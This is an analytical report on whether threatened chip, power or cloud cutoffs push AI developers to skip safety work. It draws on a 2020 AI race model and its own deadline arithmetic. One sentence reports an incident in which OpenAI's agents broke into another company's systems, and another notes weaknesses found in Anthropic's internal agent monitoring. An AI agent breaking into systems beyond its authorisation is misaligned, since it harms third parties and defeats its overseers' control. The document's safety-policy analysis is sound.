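# Threatened supply cutoffs, compressed deadlines and safety work at AI developers

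## The claim and the steps it depends on

Companies that build the most capable AI models rely mostly on others for specialised chips, data centres and electricity. These provide compute, the processing power that developers use to train models, test them and run them for customers. A few firms make the chips, and governments can decide where those firms may sell them. A developer can therefore lose compute because of someone else's decision, such as an export ban or a cloud provider's refusal to renew a contract. In this report, such a loss is called a cutoff. A cutoff is threatened when a government or supplier has announced it, or the developer expects it, but it has not yet taken effect.

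The claim is that a threatened supply cutoff makes an AI developer less careful. The developer thinks it has little time left, so it hurries, and it saves time by skipping or shortening safety work (the evaluations, safeguards, security and research meant to prevent harm from its models). If the claim is right, threatening a cutoff to slow dangerous development may make the development that continues more dangerous.

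The claim depends on four steps:

1. The developer believes the threat.
2. The threat shortens its planning horizon, meaning the period over which it expects to be able to work and for which it plans.
3. It responds by hurrying, and not by stockpiling, finding substitutes, bargaining or giving up.
4. It saves the time on safety work and not on something else.

Nobody seems to have defended or tested the whole chain of steps. Writers on AI races defend something close to the fourth step, and writers on sabotage discuss the first and third. The connection between these steps is usually assumed.

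Some papers make the opposite claim. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states answer a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Wrecking a data centre deprives a developer of an input, as a cutoff does, so the debate that followed is relevant here. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that the mere threat of sabotage could be enough to keep AI progress slow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that deterrence could leave more time to develop better alignment techniques, meaning ways to make AI systems act as their designers intend. They are unsure about the net effect, since deterrence might also escalate into war or push states to build power-seeking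 systems.

This argument is about a conditional threat, in which a developer loses its data centre if it crosses a certain line. A developer facing that threat can keep its compute by going slower, but going slower doesn't help one that expects to lose its chips in March whatever it does. This difference may explain much of the disagreement about whether threats slow developers down or speed them up, so it's worth asking which sort of threat the developer faced in each case.

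Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, divides the sabotage argument into three premises and gives them probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each conditional on the ones before. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks delay AI development by six months or more. The same arithmetic applies to the claim here. If it depends on four steps, each with a 70 percent chance of holding given the ones before, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time. The 70 percent is only an illustration, but it shows that a claim can be unlikely even when every step it depends on sounds plausible.

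### Believing the threat

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* defines deterrence as requiring a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to penalize whoever crosses it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage would meet these requirements. They argue that AI progress is gradual, so no single event shows that a line has been crossed, and that an attacker would risk nuclear retaliation, so its target might suspect a bluff.

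Much of this doubt does not apply to suppliers. A government that stops chip exports runs far less risk than one that fires missiles at a data centre, and it can act by publishing a rule. Belief is probably the easiest of the four steps when such a rule exists and has a date. It is much less certain when the developer has only heard rumours or the threat looks like a bargaining position.

### What a cutoff does to the planning horizon

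Chips are durable, so if a government bans sales, a developer can keep running the chips it has already installed but can't add more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a "compute quota", a legal limit on how much AI compute manufacturers may produce each year. This would also restrict new supply without affecting chips already in use.

Growth matters a lot, though. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab whose compute K grows exponentially from its starting level K₀:

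K(t) = K₀e^(Gt)

In the paper's scenario, compute doubles every six months (the growth rate G). If a ban froze the developer's stock of chips, a year later the developer would have a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after eighteen months an eighth. It could still train models, but a run that would have taken three months on next year's chips would take twelve on this year's. A chip ban therefore sets a deadline for buying chips, but not for finishing a model.

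A threatened cutoff may still make the developer less patient. In Gan's model, a lab that starts development a year late can follow the original path exactly with one eighth of its compute, whereas a lab that starts on time needs half. The late lab can use the compute this frees for safety research. Gan does not model a cutoff, but one that froze the lab's stock of compute would seem to remove this benefit, so a year spent on safety first would mean losing a full year of development.

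Losing electricity or rented cloud capacity, by contrast, stops work that day unless the developer has arranged another source. No developer can store a year's supply of power for a large data centre, and a customer whose cloud provider closes the account has no chips to fall back on. Such a cutoff creates a deadline in the full sense, a date after which finishing is impossible or worth much less. Sabotage can do the same. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes damage to grid connections and missile strikes on data centres, which would take away compute that the developer already has.

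The contrast between chips and power is not absolute. Chips fail, so a stock that can't be replenished slowly shrinks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips with built-in governance functions, such as location verification, which would let owners show that they still possess their chips. Verifying a chip's location doesn't stop it from running, but a chip that its seller could disable remotely would, for planning purposes, resemble a rented one.

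Often the developer fears a cutoff but doesn't know when it might come. It is then useful to consider the cutoff hazard, which is the chance in each period that supply ends, given that it has not ended yet. At a constant hazard of 5 percent a month, supply has a 46 percent chance of ending within a year and lasts 20 months on average. Even without a fixed deadline, every month of delay exposes an unfinished project to another 5 percent risk of a cutoff.

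### Hurrying and its alternatives

A shorter horizon does not by itself produce haste. If the supply of chips is threatened, the obvious response is to buy them while they are still available, as Huawei did in the 120 days before the 2020 chip ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists smuggling, methods that need less compute, and domestic supply chains as other responses that chip restrictions encourage.

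Some responses to supply restrictions can speed up progress without hurrying the work, though they may look like haste from outside. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings commentary which argues that US controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because they force engineers to learn to use limited compute more efficiently. Getting more out of each chip partly makes up for having fewer chips, and the engineers may have as much time for testing as before.

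The sabotage debate includes other options for a threatened state, which could negotiate a joint slowdown, move its AI projects into hardened underground sites, spread training over many locations, or promise massive retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, as an alternative to an all-out race, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the American research organisation RAND. The response closest to hurrying is a secret breakout. Delaney argues that when neither side can verify that the other is complying with a slowdown, each faces pressure to defect first, but he does not claim that the defector skips its safety work.

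A developer's response presumably depends on the options it has. A developer with cash and several months' warning can stockpile, while one with rented servers and a nearly finished model may have little choice but to finish the model.

### What safety work takes, and what cutting it saves

Before a release, developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do (such as help with a cyberattack) and how it behaves (such as whether it deceives its users). They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, build filters around it, protect it against theft, and fix problems found in testing. Outside organisations often run their own tests.

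Much of this takes calendar time because it has to happen in sequence. Testers need something close to the finished model, and if they get a bad result, the developer has to fix the problem before they test again. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators get anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. With the longer periods, they can design tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Less time makes false negatives more likely, meaning that testers miss dangerous capabilities the model has. By comparison, OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launching GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4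 Technical Report* (2023).

Safety work also takes compute, though perhaps less than one would expect. Gan's scenario gives 50 percent of a lab's compute to capability research (the work of building stronger models), 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same split. These are reference values for a scenario, not measurements, but they allow a rough estimate of what a lab in a hurry would gain by taking compute from each budget.

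Take Gan's equation for research speed, with the paper's illustrative assumption that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. Let T be the length of the development programme at the usual split, which Gan puts at 18 months, and let γ be half the growth rate of compute. If the lab multiplies the share of capability research by r, the new length T′ satisfies

e^(γT′) − 1 = (e^(γT) − 1) / √r

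The comparison does not depend on how much better models speed up research. Moving all safety compute into capability research raises capability research's share from 50 to 55 percent, so r is 1.1 and the programme takes about 17.5 months, a saving of roughly two weeks. Moving all customer compute instead raises the share to 95 percent, so r is 1.9 and the programme takes about 14.6 months, a saving of more than three months. Customers bring in money, and a lab may be unwilling to cut their compute. Still, on these numbers, a developer short of compute has little to gain from cutting its safety budget.

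The temptation to skip tests must then come mainly from time pressure in the weeks between training a model and releasing it. The fourth step therefore requires more than it seems to. A cutoff that threatens training gives a developer no direct reason to skip tests that come after training. It does if the developer needs to release the model before the cutoff, perhaps for revenue, if the next training run needs the same staff and chips, or if the company's own rules require it to halt training to run the tests.

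A developer can cut a good deal of safety work without outsiders noticing. Outsiders may notice that a report is missing or that an outside tester had only a few days, but they generally cannot see how often staff repeated a test, whether anyone acted on a worrying result, or how many people worked on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces, which gives them little view of how developers monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally. The exceptions are recent and small. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI investigating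 an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

Compute budgets are no easier to check. According to Gan, a regulator enforcing a minimum share for safety would have to observe how the lab classifies its compute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention press reports from 2024 that OpenAI had broken a promise to give 20 percent of its secured compute to a team working on the alignment of very capable systems. Outsiders learned of the reported shortfall from journalists, and it suggests that safety work can go short of compute even when no supplier has threatened a cutoff.

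### Three kinds of time pressure

Arguments about haste in AI often run together three situations that can affect safety work differently.

A race may be short because little work remains. A developer two months from a finished model hasn't had any time taken away from it, and can choose between collecting the prize soon and taking a little longer to work with more care.

A deadline limits the time for work without reducing the amount of work. Suppose a developer has twelve months of work left and will lose its power supply in eight. It would have to give up some ambition, some quality or some safety work, even if it were the only AI developer in the world. Gan's model is useful here because its deadline is a fixed limit on delay. The limit represents a lead over a rival, but the rival makes no moves in the model, so one can study the effect of limited time separately from competition.

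A rival puts pressure on a developer even without a deadline, because for as long as the rival exists, each month of care carries a risk that somebody else gets there first. Most of the literature is about this kind of pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that a race would probably shorten the time available for work on alignment and divert resources from safety research. RAND has modelled the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of moving first and the perceived risks, such as losing control of an AI system. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI leaders who increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary and a lab that cannot risk slowing down alone. But rivalry can also encourage restraint. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the threat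 that everyone will race later gives firms a reason to hold back now.

A threatened cutoff of electricity or cloud capacity creates a deadline, but a threatened cutoff of chips mostly does not. A chip cutoff does add to the pressure from rivals if it falls on one developer while others go on buying. Findings about races are therefore of little use for understanding cutoffs unless it is clear which input is at risk and who else would lose it.

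### What evidence each step would need

Good evidence for the first step would be signs of belief that come at some expense to the developer, such as emergency purchases, contracts with second suppliers, or internal plans that include the date. Public statements are weak evidence because companies have reason to exaggerate their fear when lobbying against a ban and to hide it when reassuring investors.

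Evidence for a shorter horizon would be that the developer's plans from before the threat included long projects that its later plans dropped, rather than merely delayed. A larger order for chips would not settle this, since the developer may be stockpiling to keep its horizon as long as it was.

Checking the third step requires dates for training runs and releases. If the developer hurried, it will have moved some of them earlier than it had planned before the threat. An early release alone proves little, because better methods could also explain it.

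To check the fourth step, an observer would need to know what safety work the developer planned and what it did, and what happened to customer service, product features and other research over the same months. A developer that cut everything by a fifth was hurrying or short of money, but did not single out safety. Developers compete whether or not anyone threatens their supplies, so the most informative comparison would be between developers that faced the same rivals but differed in whether they expected a cutoff.

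## A 2020 race model in which the length of the race decides safety

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) models teams that compete to dominate a field of AI and choose whether to take safety precautions. In the model, a race that is short because little work remains is enough to turn a group of careful developers into a careless one. The model's numbers are illustrative, because there was little data on real AI races to fit it to.

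### The rules of the race

The race is W development steps long. In each round, two teams share a benefit b, roughly the revenue from their intermediate products, in proportion to their speed. The team that finishes first wins a prize B, and teams that finish together split it. A safe team pays a cost c each round and moves at a speed of one step per round. An unsafe team doesn't pay c and moves at a higher speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds.

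A team that never takes precautions has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and a team that skips them half the time has half that risk. In each round there is also a probability p_fo that others find out a team is being unsafe, in which case that team earns nothing that round and a safe rival gets all of b.

In most of the examples, B is 10,000, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. With these values, an unsafe team finishes a 100-round race in 67 rounds. Two safe teams each earn 2 per round and spend half of that on safety, a large share that matters for the long-race results below.

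Each team follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team plays safe in the first round, then copies its rival's move from the previous round.

Han and colleagues did not assume that developers work out the best strategy. They used evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread because others copy the successful ones. In a population of 100 developers, A compares its average payoff f_A with B's payoff f_B, and switches to B's strategy with probability

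1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

Here β measures how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0.1, a value often used in the paper, a developer copies another's strategy 73 percent of the time if it earns 10 less than the other, and half the time if both earn the same. Developers also occasionally try a different strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can come back.

### The prize per round

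Race length matters because it determines how large B/W, the prize spread over the rounds, is relative to b. If W is 100, the prize is worth 100 a round, or 25 times b. If W is 1,000,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and nearly all the money comes from ordinary business during the race.

The table shows average payoffs per round for both race lengths, calculated from the model's formulas with a setback probability of 0.6 and no chance of detection.

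| Team and rival | W = 100 | W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team, safe rival | 51.0 | 1.005 |
| Safe team, unsafe rival | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe team, safe rival | 61.0 | 0.97 |
| Unsafe team, unsafe rival | 30.8 | 0.80 |

In the short race, two safe teams earn 51 each and two unsafe teams earn about 31 each, so both do better if both are careful. But a team that drops its precautions while its rival stays safe earns 61, even with a 60 percent chance of losing everything. In the long race, doing the same slightly lowers its payoff, from 1.005 to 0.97. In simulations at this level of risk, unsafe teams came to dominate the short race, and the two safer strategies came to dominate the long one.

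Han and colleagues kept the prize at 10,000 while they varied the number of rounds, so in a longer race the prize made up less of a developer's total income. "Length" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what changes. A race of 100 rounds for a prize of 1 would come out much like the race of a million rounds for a prize of 10,000. For a real developer, the relevant factors are then how much of the income it hopes for depends on finishing first, and how soon the race will be decided.

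### Two thresholds in a short race

When the prize dwarfs everything else, b and c drop out and two simple thresholds remain.

The first tells us when developers as a group do better by being safe. Two safe teams finish together after W rounds and get B/2 each, which is B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe teams also tie, but they do it in W/s rounds, so each gets sB/(2W) per round if it escapes a setback. Safety is better for the group if 1 > s(1 − p_r), that is, if

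p_r > 1 − 1/s

The second threshold tells us when safety spreads. Suppose half the field is safe and half unsafe. A safe team gets B/(2W) against another safe team and practically nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team, if it avoids a setback, gets sB/W against a safe team and sB/(2W) against another unsafe one. The safe teams earn more on average if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it does better than the other when the population is evenly split between the two. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is more likely than the other to spread from a single newcomer to everyone. In a short race, the second threshold is the same for always safe and conditionally safe developers.

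With s = 1.5, the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 create three zones. Above 0.78, unsafe development is so risky that developers abandon it without outside pressure (the "compliance zone"). Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and also gives developers the higher average payoff (the "innovation zone"). Between the two is the "dilemma zone", where everyone would earn more if everyone were safe, but unsafe developers earn more than the safe ones they meet, so others copy them. For short races, Han and colleagues see a case for regulation in this zone. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds sanctions and rewards to the model. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which reviews this line of work, unconditional sanctions can lower welfare in some short races.

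But "welfare" here means the developers' average payoff, which excludes any harm an unsafe system might do to people outside the race. Counting that harm would presumably make safety the better outcome at much lower levels of risk, and much of the innovation zone would become part of the dilemma.

The dilemma also arises when the gain in speed is small. In the lab scenario described earlier, moving all safety compute into capability research shortened an 18-month programme by about two weeks, which corresponds to an s of roughly 1.03. The thresholds are then 0.03 and 0.68. Because the model assumes that the winner takes everything, a team that is 3 percent faster still wins the whole prize, and unsafe development spreads over a wide range of risks even though it saves very little time. If a developer that came second by two weeks kept most of its customers, the temptation would be much weaker.

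### How the thresholds change with length

The supporting material to *To regulate or not* also gives exact conditions for any number of rounds. The conditions below are for s = 1.5 and no detection.

| Rounds | Prize per round | Setback risk above which all do better safe | Setback risk above which conditional safety beats unsafe play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
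| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Shortening the race makes it less safe only at some risks and lengths. At a setback risk of 0.6, safe development wins in races longer than about 2,900 rounds and unsafe development wins in shorter ones. Cutting a race from 4,000 rounds to 2,000 would therefore shift the population to unsafe development, but cutting it from a million rounds to 10,000, or from 1,000 to 100, would not change which side wins. At a risk of 0.9, conditional safety wins at all four lengths, and at 0.1, unsafe development does.

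Race length matters mostly because a conditionally safe developer retaliates, speeding up when its rival is unsafe. It then stops losing most of each round's revenue to the rival, and in a long race that revenue makes up nearly all of the payoff. In a short race the retaliation comes too late, because the unsafe rival is half a step ahead after the first round, keeps that lead and takes the whole prize. Race length matters less for a developer that is safe whatever its rival does. That developer beats unsafe play only if the setback risk is above 0.78 in the 100-round race, or above 0.64 in the million-round race.

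Detection works similarly. An unsafe team that is caught loses one round's revenue, which hardly matters when a much larger prize is close. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version in which the team loses its revenue for many later rounds too. This did not change the short-race results, while in the long race it had the same effect as certain detection.

### When more risk-taking helps in a long race

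In the longest race in the table, the order of the thresholds is reversed. Between setback risks of 0.25 and 0.50, developers settle on safe behaviour even though they would earn more on average if they all took risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range, the opposite of what they recommend for the dilemma in a short race.

The upper limit of 0.50 follows from how much safety costs. In a very long race with no detection, the limit equals 2c/b, the share of a safe team's income spent on precautions. If precautions took a tenth of income instead of half, the limit would be 0.10, and few people would want developers to take more risk than that to save a tenth of their revenue.

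The lower limit of 0.25 depends on a questionable assumption. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe team is unsafe in every round but the first, yet the payoff formula gives it no setback risk. Later descriptions of the model explain this by applying the setback only to teams that win. In a million-round race, however, the loser keeps nearly as much money as the winner, so the exemption is valuable. If the conditional team faced the same risk as its rival, it would beat unsafe play only above 0.50, and the zone in which developers are too careful would disappear. The formulas give the same result if a setback also wipes out the rival's earnings, a case Han and colleagues did examine.

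Detection can also make teams too cautious in another way. With a detection probability of 0.5 and a setback risk of 0.1, two unsafe teams earn an average of 1.35 each per round, while two safe teams earn only 1. But a safe team facing an unsafe one averages 1.8, because it collects the whole benefit whenever its rival is caught. In an evenly mixed field, safe teams average 1.4 and unsafe teams about 1.2, so safety spreads even though teams earn more when all are unsafe than when all are safe. Han and colleagues suggest less monitoring in such cases, which is reasonable if only the developers bear losses.

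### More teams and unequal connections

Additional competitors make the short race worse. With N teams the first threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, but the second becomes

1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

With five teams and s = 1.5, the dilemma zone widens and runs from 0.33 to 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team wins. Extra teams also widen the zone in long races, though there the problem is again that teams take too little risk by the model's measure.

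In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to meet and copy every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed developers on networks and compared races of 100 and 1,000,000 rounds. A regular grid, in which each developer had four neighbours, hardly changed the results. Networks with a few highly connected developers and many poorly connected ones made unsafe play less common at both lengths. This reduced the dilemma in the short race without eliminating it, and left little need to encourage risk-taking in the long race.

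The highly connected developers tended to be safe in the short race, and making them permanently safe led many others to be safe too. In the long race, making only the best-connected of a thousand developers permanently safe was usually enough to make everybody safe. But these benefits depend on well-connected developers earning more because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, the results returned to roughly those of the basic model. Race length still matters on unequal networks, but less than in the original version.

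In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race. Every pair faced the same rule for when the race would end, so the experiment did not test the effect of length.

### Less work or less time

In this model, a race is shorter when it requires less work, whereas a cutoff limits the time available. Suppose two developers in a 100-round race learn that their electricity will stop after round 80. W is still 100, the prize is still worth 100 a round, and the thresholds are unchanged. The formulas don't include the cutoff date because in this model, unlike Gan's, no team ever runs out of time.

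So the finding that short races are unsafe doesn't show that cutoffs make developers unsafe. A cutoff could make them more or less safe, depending on its date. If only an unsafe team can meet the date, the temptation to neglect safety should increase. If nobody can meet it, the prize is gone and teams earn only the revenue of each round, as in a long race (worked examples follow).

Letting the race end at random doesn't close this gap. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), the race continues from round to round with a certain probability and lasts W rounds on average. Like a supply cutoff, the end of the race can come at any time, but the prize can still be won when it does. A developer that loses its power supply halfway through a project has nothing to release.

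The numerical thresholds don't carry over either, because they depend on averaging payoffs per round. Two unsafe teams split the same prize as two safe ones. They come out ahead at low risk only because they finish after 67 rounds, and the averaging in effect treats them as earning at the same rate during the time they saved. If a developer has no chips or power after the cutoff, much of that time may be worthless. If it is worth nothing and safe teams can still finish before the cutoff, only total winnings matter. The lower threshold then drops to zero, since two unsafe teams gain nothing by tying earlier and may lose everything, and the upper threshold becomes 0.67. Unsafe development would still spread over a wide range of risk levels, and developers would be worse off for it at any of them.

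The reason that retaliation and detection fail in a short race does carry over to a threatened cutoff. Both take away current revenue, which matters little to a developer about to win something much larger. If a developer is already close to finishing when it hears of a cutoff, the threat of a fine or a few lost customers probably won't restrain it much. The cutoff may weaken these deterrents further, but they were already weak because the developer was close to finishing.

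The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, points out that believing in a race can have the consequences of a race, even if there isn't one. A developer that wrongly thinks it is near the finish would presumably cut the same corners as one that really is. Similarly, a developer could hurry because of a cutoff that never comes.

Han and colleagues note that unsafe work, if discovered, could lengthen the race, an effect their model leaves out. This effect might make teams more cautious when they face a cutoff. A team that has to repeat three months of work loses only those three months if there is no time limit, but it may lose the whole project if a cutoff is four months away. Skipping the tests that would have caught the problem early is therefore riskier under a cutoff.

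Two further assumptions limit how well the model applies to a threatened developer. In the model, strategies spread because developers watch each other's results over many races, while a company about to lose its chips decides once, perhaps with no example to copy. The model also makes dropping safety precautions the only way to go faster. Teams can't buy spare chips, cancel a product or take compute from customers, so the model cannot show that a developer in a hurry would cut safety work before anything else.

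## What a deadline adds: worked models of a developer running out of time

The two illustrations below show what a deadline changes by removing the rival from the 2020 race model and adding a date on which supply ends. They are this report's own arithmetic, not published results. They keep the model's 100 steps of work, its speeds of 1 and 1.5 steps per round, and a setback risk that rises in proportion to the share of unsafe rounds, up to 60 percent.

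### A cutoff on a known date

Suppose that supply ends after round D and that the developer wins the prize only if it has completed all 100 steps by then. If it is unsafe in a share x of the rounds, it completes D(1 − x) + 1.5Dx steps. Setting this equal to 100 gives the smallest share that meets the date:

x = (W − D) / ((s − 1)D)

Multiplying x by 0.6 gives the setback risk.

| Supply ends after round | Unsafe rounds needed | Share of all rounds | Setback risk |
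|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 20 | 22% | 13% |
| 80 | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| 70 | 60 | 86% | 51% |
| 66.7 | 66.7 | 100% | 60% |
| 60 | cannot finish | – | 0% |

The risk rises because an unsafe round gains only half a step over a safe one. For each round of supply the developer loses, it has to make two more rounds unsafe, and it has fewer rounds in total. Losing one round adds about 1.2 percentage points of risk when the cutoff is near round 100, and about 2.4 points when it is near round 70.

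If the deadline is less than 66.7 rounds away, even a developer that is unsafe all the time can't finish soon enough to win the prize. It has no reason to hurry, because it can earn only the revenue from its ordinary business. In the race model, that revenue is 4 a round and safety costs 1. The developer does better by working safely, which earns a certain 3 a round, than by working unsafely, which carries a 60 percent chance of losing all the revenue and so earns 1.6 on average.

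If the cutoff comes after more than 66.7 rounds, the prize doesn't have to be large to make hurrying worthwhile. With a cutoff after round 70, it has to be worth more than about 160, or 40 rounds of revenue. The prize in the race model is 10,000. The percentages depend more on how risk builds up. If each unsafe round carried the same independent chance of a setback, and the cumulative risk reached 60 percent after 66.7 unsafe rounds, the risks for cutoffs after rounds 90, 80 and 70 would be 24, 42 and 56 percent. The risk would still rise as the cutoff moved earlier, up to 66.7 rounds, and then fall to zero.

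Early warning doesn't make the developer safer in this model. To meet a cutoff after round 80, it needs 40 unsafe rounds whether it learns of the cutoff at the start or at round 40. If it learns after round 40, it can't finish in time, so it has no reason to hurry. Early warning helps only if the developer uses the time for something else, such as arranging another supply.

The sudden drop to zero assumes the developer knows exactly how much work is left. Suppose supply ends after round 60 and the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that 80 steps will be enough. It can complete 80 steps by being unsafe in two thirds of the rounds, at a setback risk of 40 percent. Its expected prize is then 1,800, ten times what it would earn from safe work, so it hurries even though it will probably miss the deadline. Developers rarely know how much work a new model still needs, so in practice the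 pressure probably fades gradually and continues after finishing becomes unlikely.

A developer may also be able to shrink the project. If it settles for a model that takes 80 steps, it can meet a cutoff after round 80 with no unsafe rounds. Whether it cuts safety work or shrinks the project then depends on how much less the smaller model is worth.

### A threat without a date

Now suppose that the developer doesn't know when supply will end, and that the cutoff hazard is h per round. Safe work needs 100 rounds of supply and unsafe work needs 66.7, so hurrying avoids 33.3 rounds of exposure to the threat. Counting only the prize, being unsafe throughout gives a better chance of winning than being safe throughout if

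(1 − p_r)(1 − h)^66.7 > (1 − h)^100

or, after dividing both sides by (1 − h)^66.7,

p_r < 1 − (1 − h)^33.3

With a hazard of 1 percent a round, the developer would accept a setback risk of up to 28 percent. That limit would rise to 49 percent with a hazard of 2 percent, and to 82 percent with a hazard of 5 percent. If the 100 rounds stood for the 18-month programme in Gan's scenario, these hazards would be about 5, 11 and 25 percent a month.

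The developer can also be unsafe in only some rounds. If it chooses the share of unsafe rounds that gives it the best chance of winning, then with the race model's setback risk it is safe in every round when the hazard is below about 1.2 percent a round. Above that level, the share of unsafe rounds rises with the hazard. The table compares this developer with one that knows the date.

| Rounds until supply ends (exactly, or on average) | Setback risk, known date | Setback risk, unknown date |
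|---|---|---|
| 90 | 13% | 0% |
| 80 | 30% | 2% |
| 70 | 51% | 7% |
| 60 | 0% | 13% |
| 40 | 0% | 28% |
| 20 | 0% | 52% |

A known cutoff date is far more dangerous when the developer can only just meet it, because a developer that would otherwise certainly fail will probably finish in time if it hurries. When the date is unknown, saving a round improves the odds of finishing only slightly, so a cutoff that comes after 80 rounds on average leads to almost no corner-cutting. But with an unknown date, the pressure to cut corners continues even when the developer is unlikely to finish, since supply might last longer than expected.

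The highest risks in the last column belong to projects with almost no chance of success. If supply lasts 20 rounds on average, a developer wins the prize 1.3 percent of the time with the best plan, which is reckless, and 0.6 percent of the time by being careful throughout. With odds this low, a company with other products to sell might reasonably drop the project.

### Stockpiles

Suppose the developer has stored enough of the threatened input for ten more rounds of work. If it knows the cutoff date, the stockpile in effect postpones the cutoff. A cutoff after round 80 becomes one after round 90, and the setback risk falls from 30 to 13 percent. But a cutoff after round 60 becomes one after round 70, and the risk rises from zero to 51 percent, because the developer now has just enough to finish if it hurries. Only a stockpile large enough for the whole job at the safe speed is sure to remove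 the pressure to hurry.

When the date is unknown, a small stockpile makes the developer more likely to finish but no less willing to take risks. With 50 rounds in store and a hazard of 2 percent, safe work needs 50 rounds of outside supply instead of 100, and its chance of finishing rises from 13 to 36 percent. Unsafe work's chance rises in the same proportion, so the developer still accepts a setback risk of up to 49 percent. This limit falls only once the stockpile exceeds the 66.7 rounds that unsafe work takes, reaching 33 percent with 80 rounds in store and zero with 100.

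These figures fit a supply that the developer uses up, such as generator fuel. Chips keep working after a sales ban, so the developer slows down instead of stopping. If it worked at half speed after round 80, it would finish safely in round 120. With no rival, that delay might do it little harm, though the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests that being behind is itself a reason to take risks.

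### When careless work causes delays

The illustrations so far leave out the possibility that careless work has to be redone. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release about research on software deadlines, gives the example of a shortcut that shut a plant.

Suppose that each unsafe round creates a quarter of a step of rework on average. Unsafe work then advances 1.25 steps a round instead of 1.5. To meet a cutoff after round 90, the developer must now be unsafe in 40 rounds instead of 20, and its setback risk rises from 13 to 27 percent. To meet a cutoff after round 80, it must be unsafe in every round, and it can't meet an earlier cutoff. Rework therefore narrows the range of cutoffs worth hurrying for, but the developer does more unsafe work to meet those within the range.

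If the date is unknown, rework makes the developer more careful. Hurrying saves only 20 rounds instead of 33.3, so at a hazard of 2 percent the highest acceptable setback risk falls from 49 to 33 percent. If unsafe rounds create more than half a step of rework, careful work is faster, and neither kind of threat gives the developer a reason to skip it. The effect of a threat therefore depends largely on which precautions the developer could skip. Leaving out checks on a training run may take more time than it saves, while leaving out a test for dangerous capabilities may never delay the developer.

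### Shortcuts when most deadlines are unrealistic

The press release describes an economic model from Austin's *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), in which shortcuts also become more common and then disappear. Two software developers work for a manager who can't detect shortcuts. Each has an unrealistic deadline with probability p, and can then admit to being late or meet the date by lowering quality. Being the only one who is late harms a developer's career, while poor software harms both developers' reputations.

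Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested the model with a penalty of 4 for being late alone and 2 for taking a shortcut alone. If both developers always admit to being late, one with an unrealistic deadline expects a penalty of 4(1 − p), because the other has a realistic deadline with probability 1 − p, leaving the first late alone. Once p reaches 0.5, this is no worse than the penalty for a shortcut. The model therefore predicts that developers take shortcuts more often as p rises to 0.5 and then stop taking them, because lateness is by then too common to be embarrassing.

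In the first experiment, 48 students chose between quality and punctuality, with p set at 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. In the second, students did real programming tasks. Very frequent unrealistic deadlines reduced shortcuts, but p had to be higher than the model predicted. This supports the idea that admitting to delays gets easier when everyone is late, at least among students playing for small sums.

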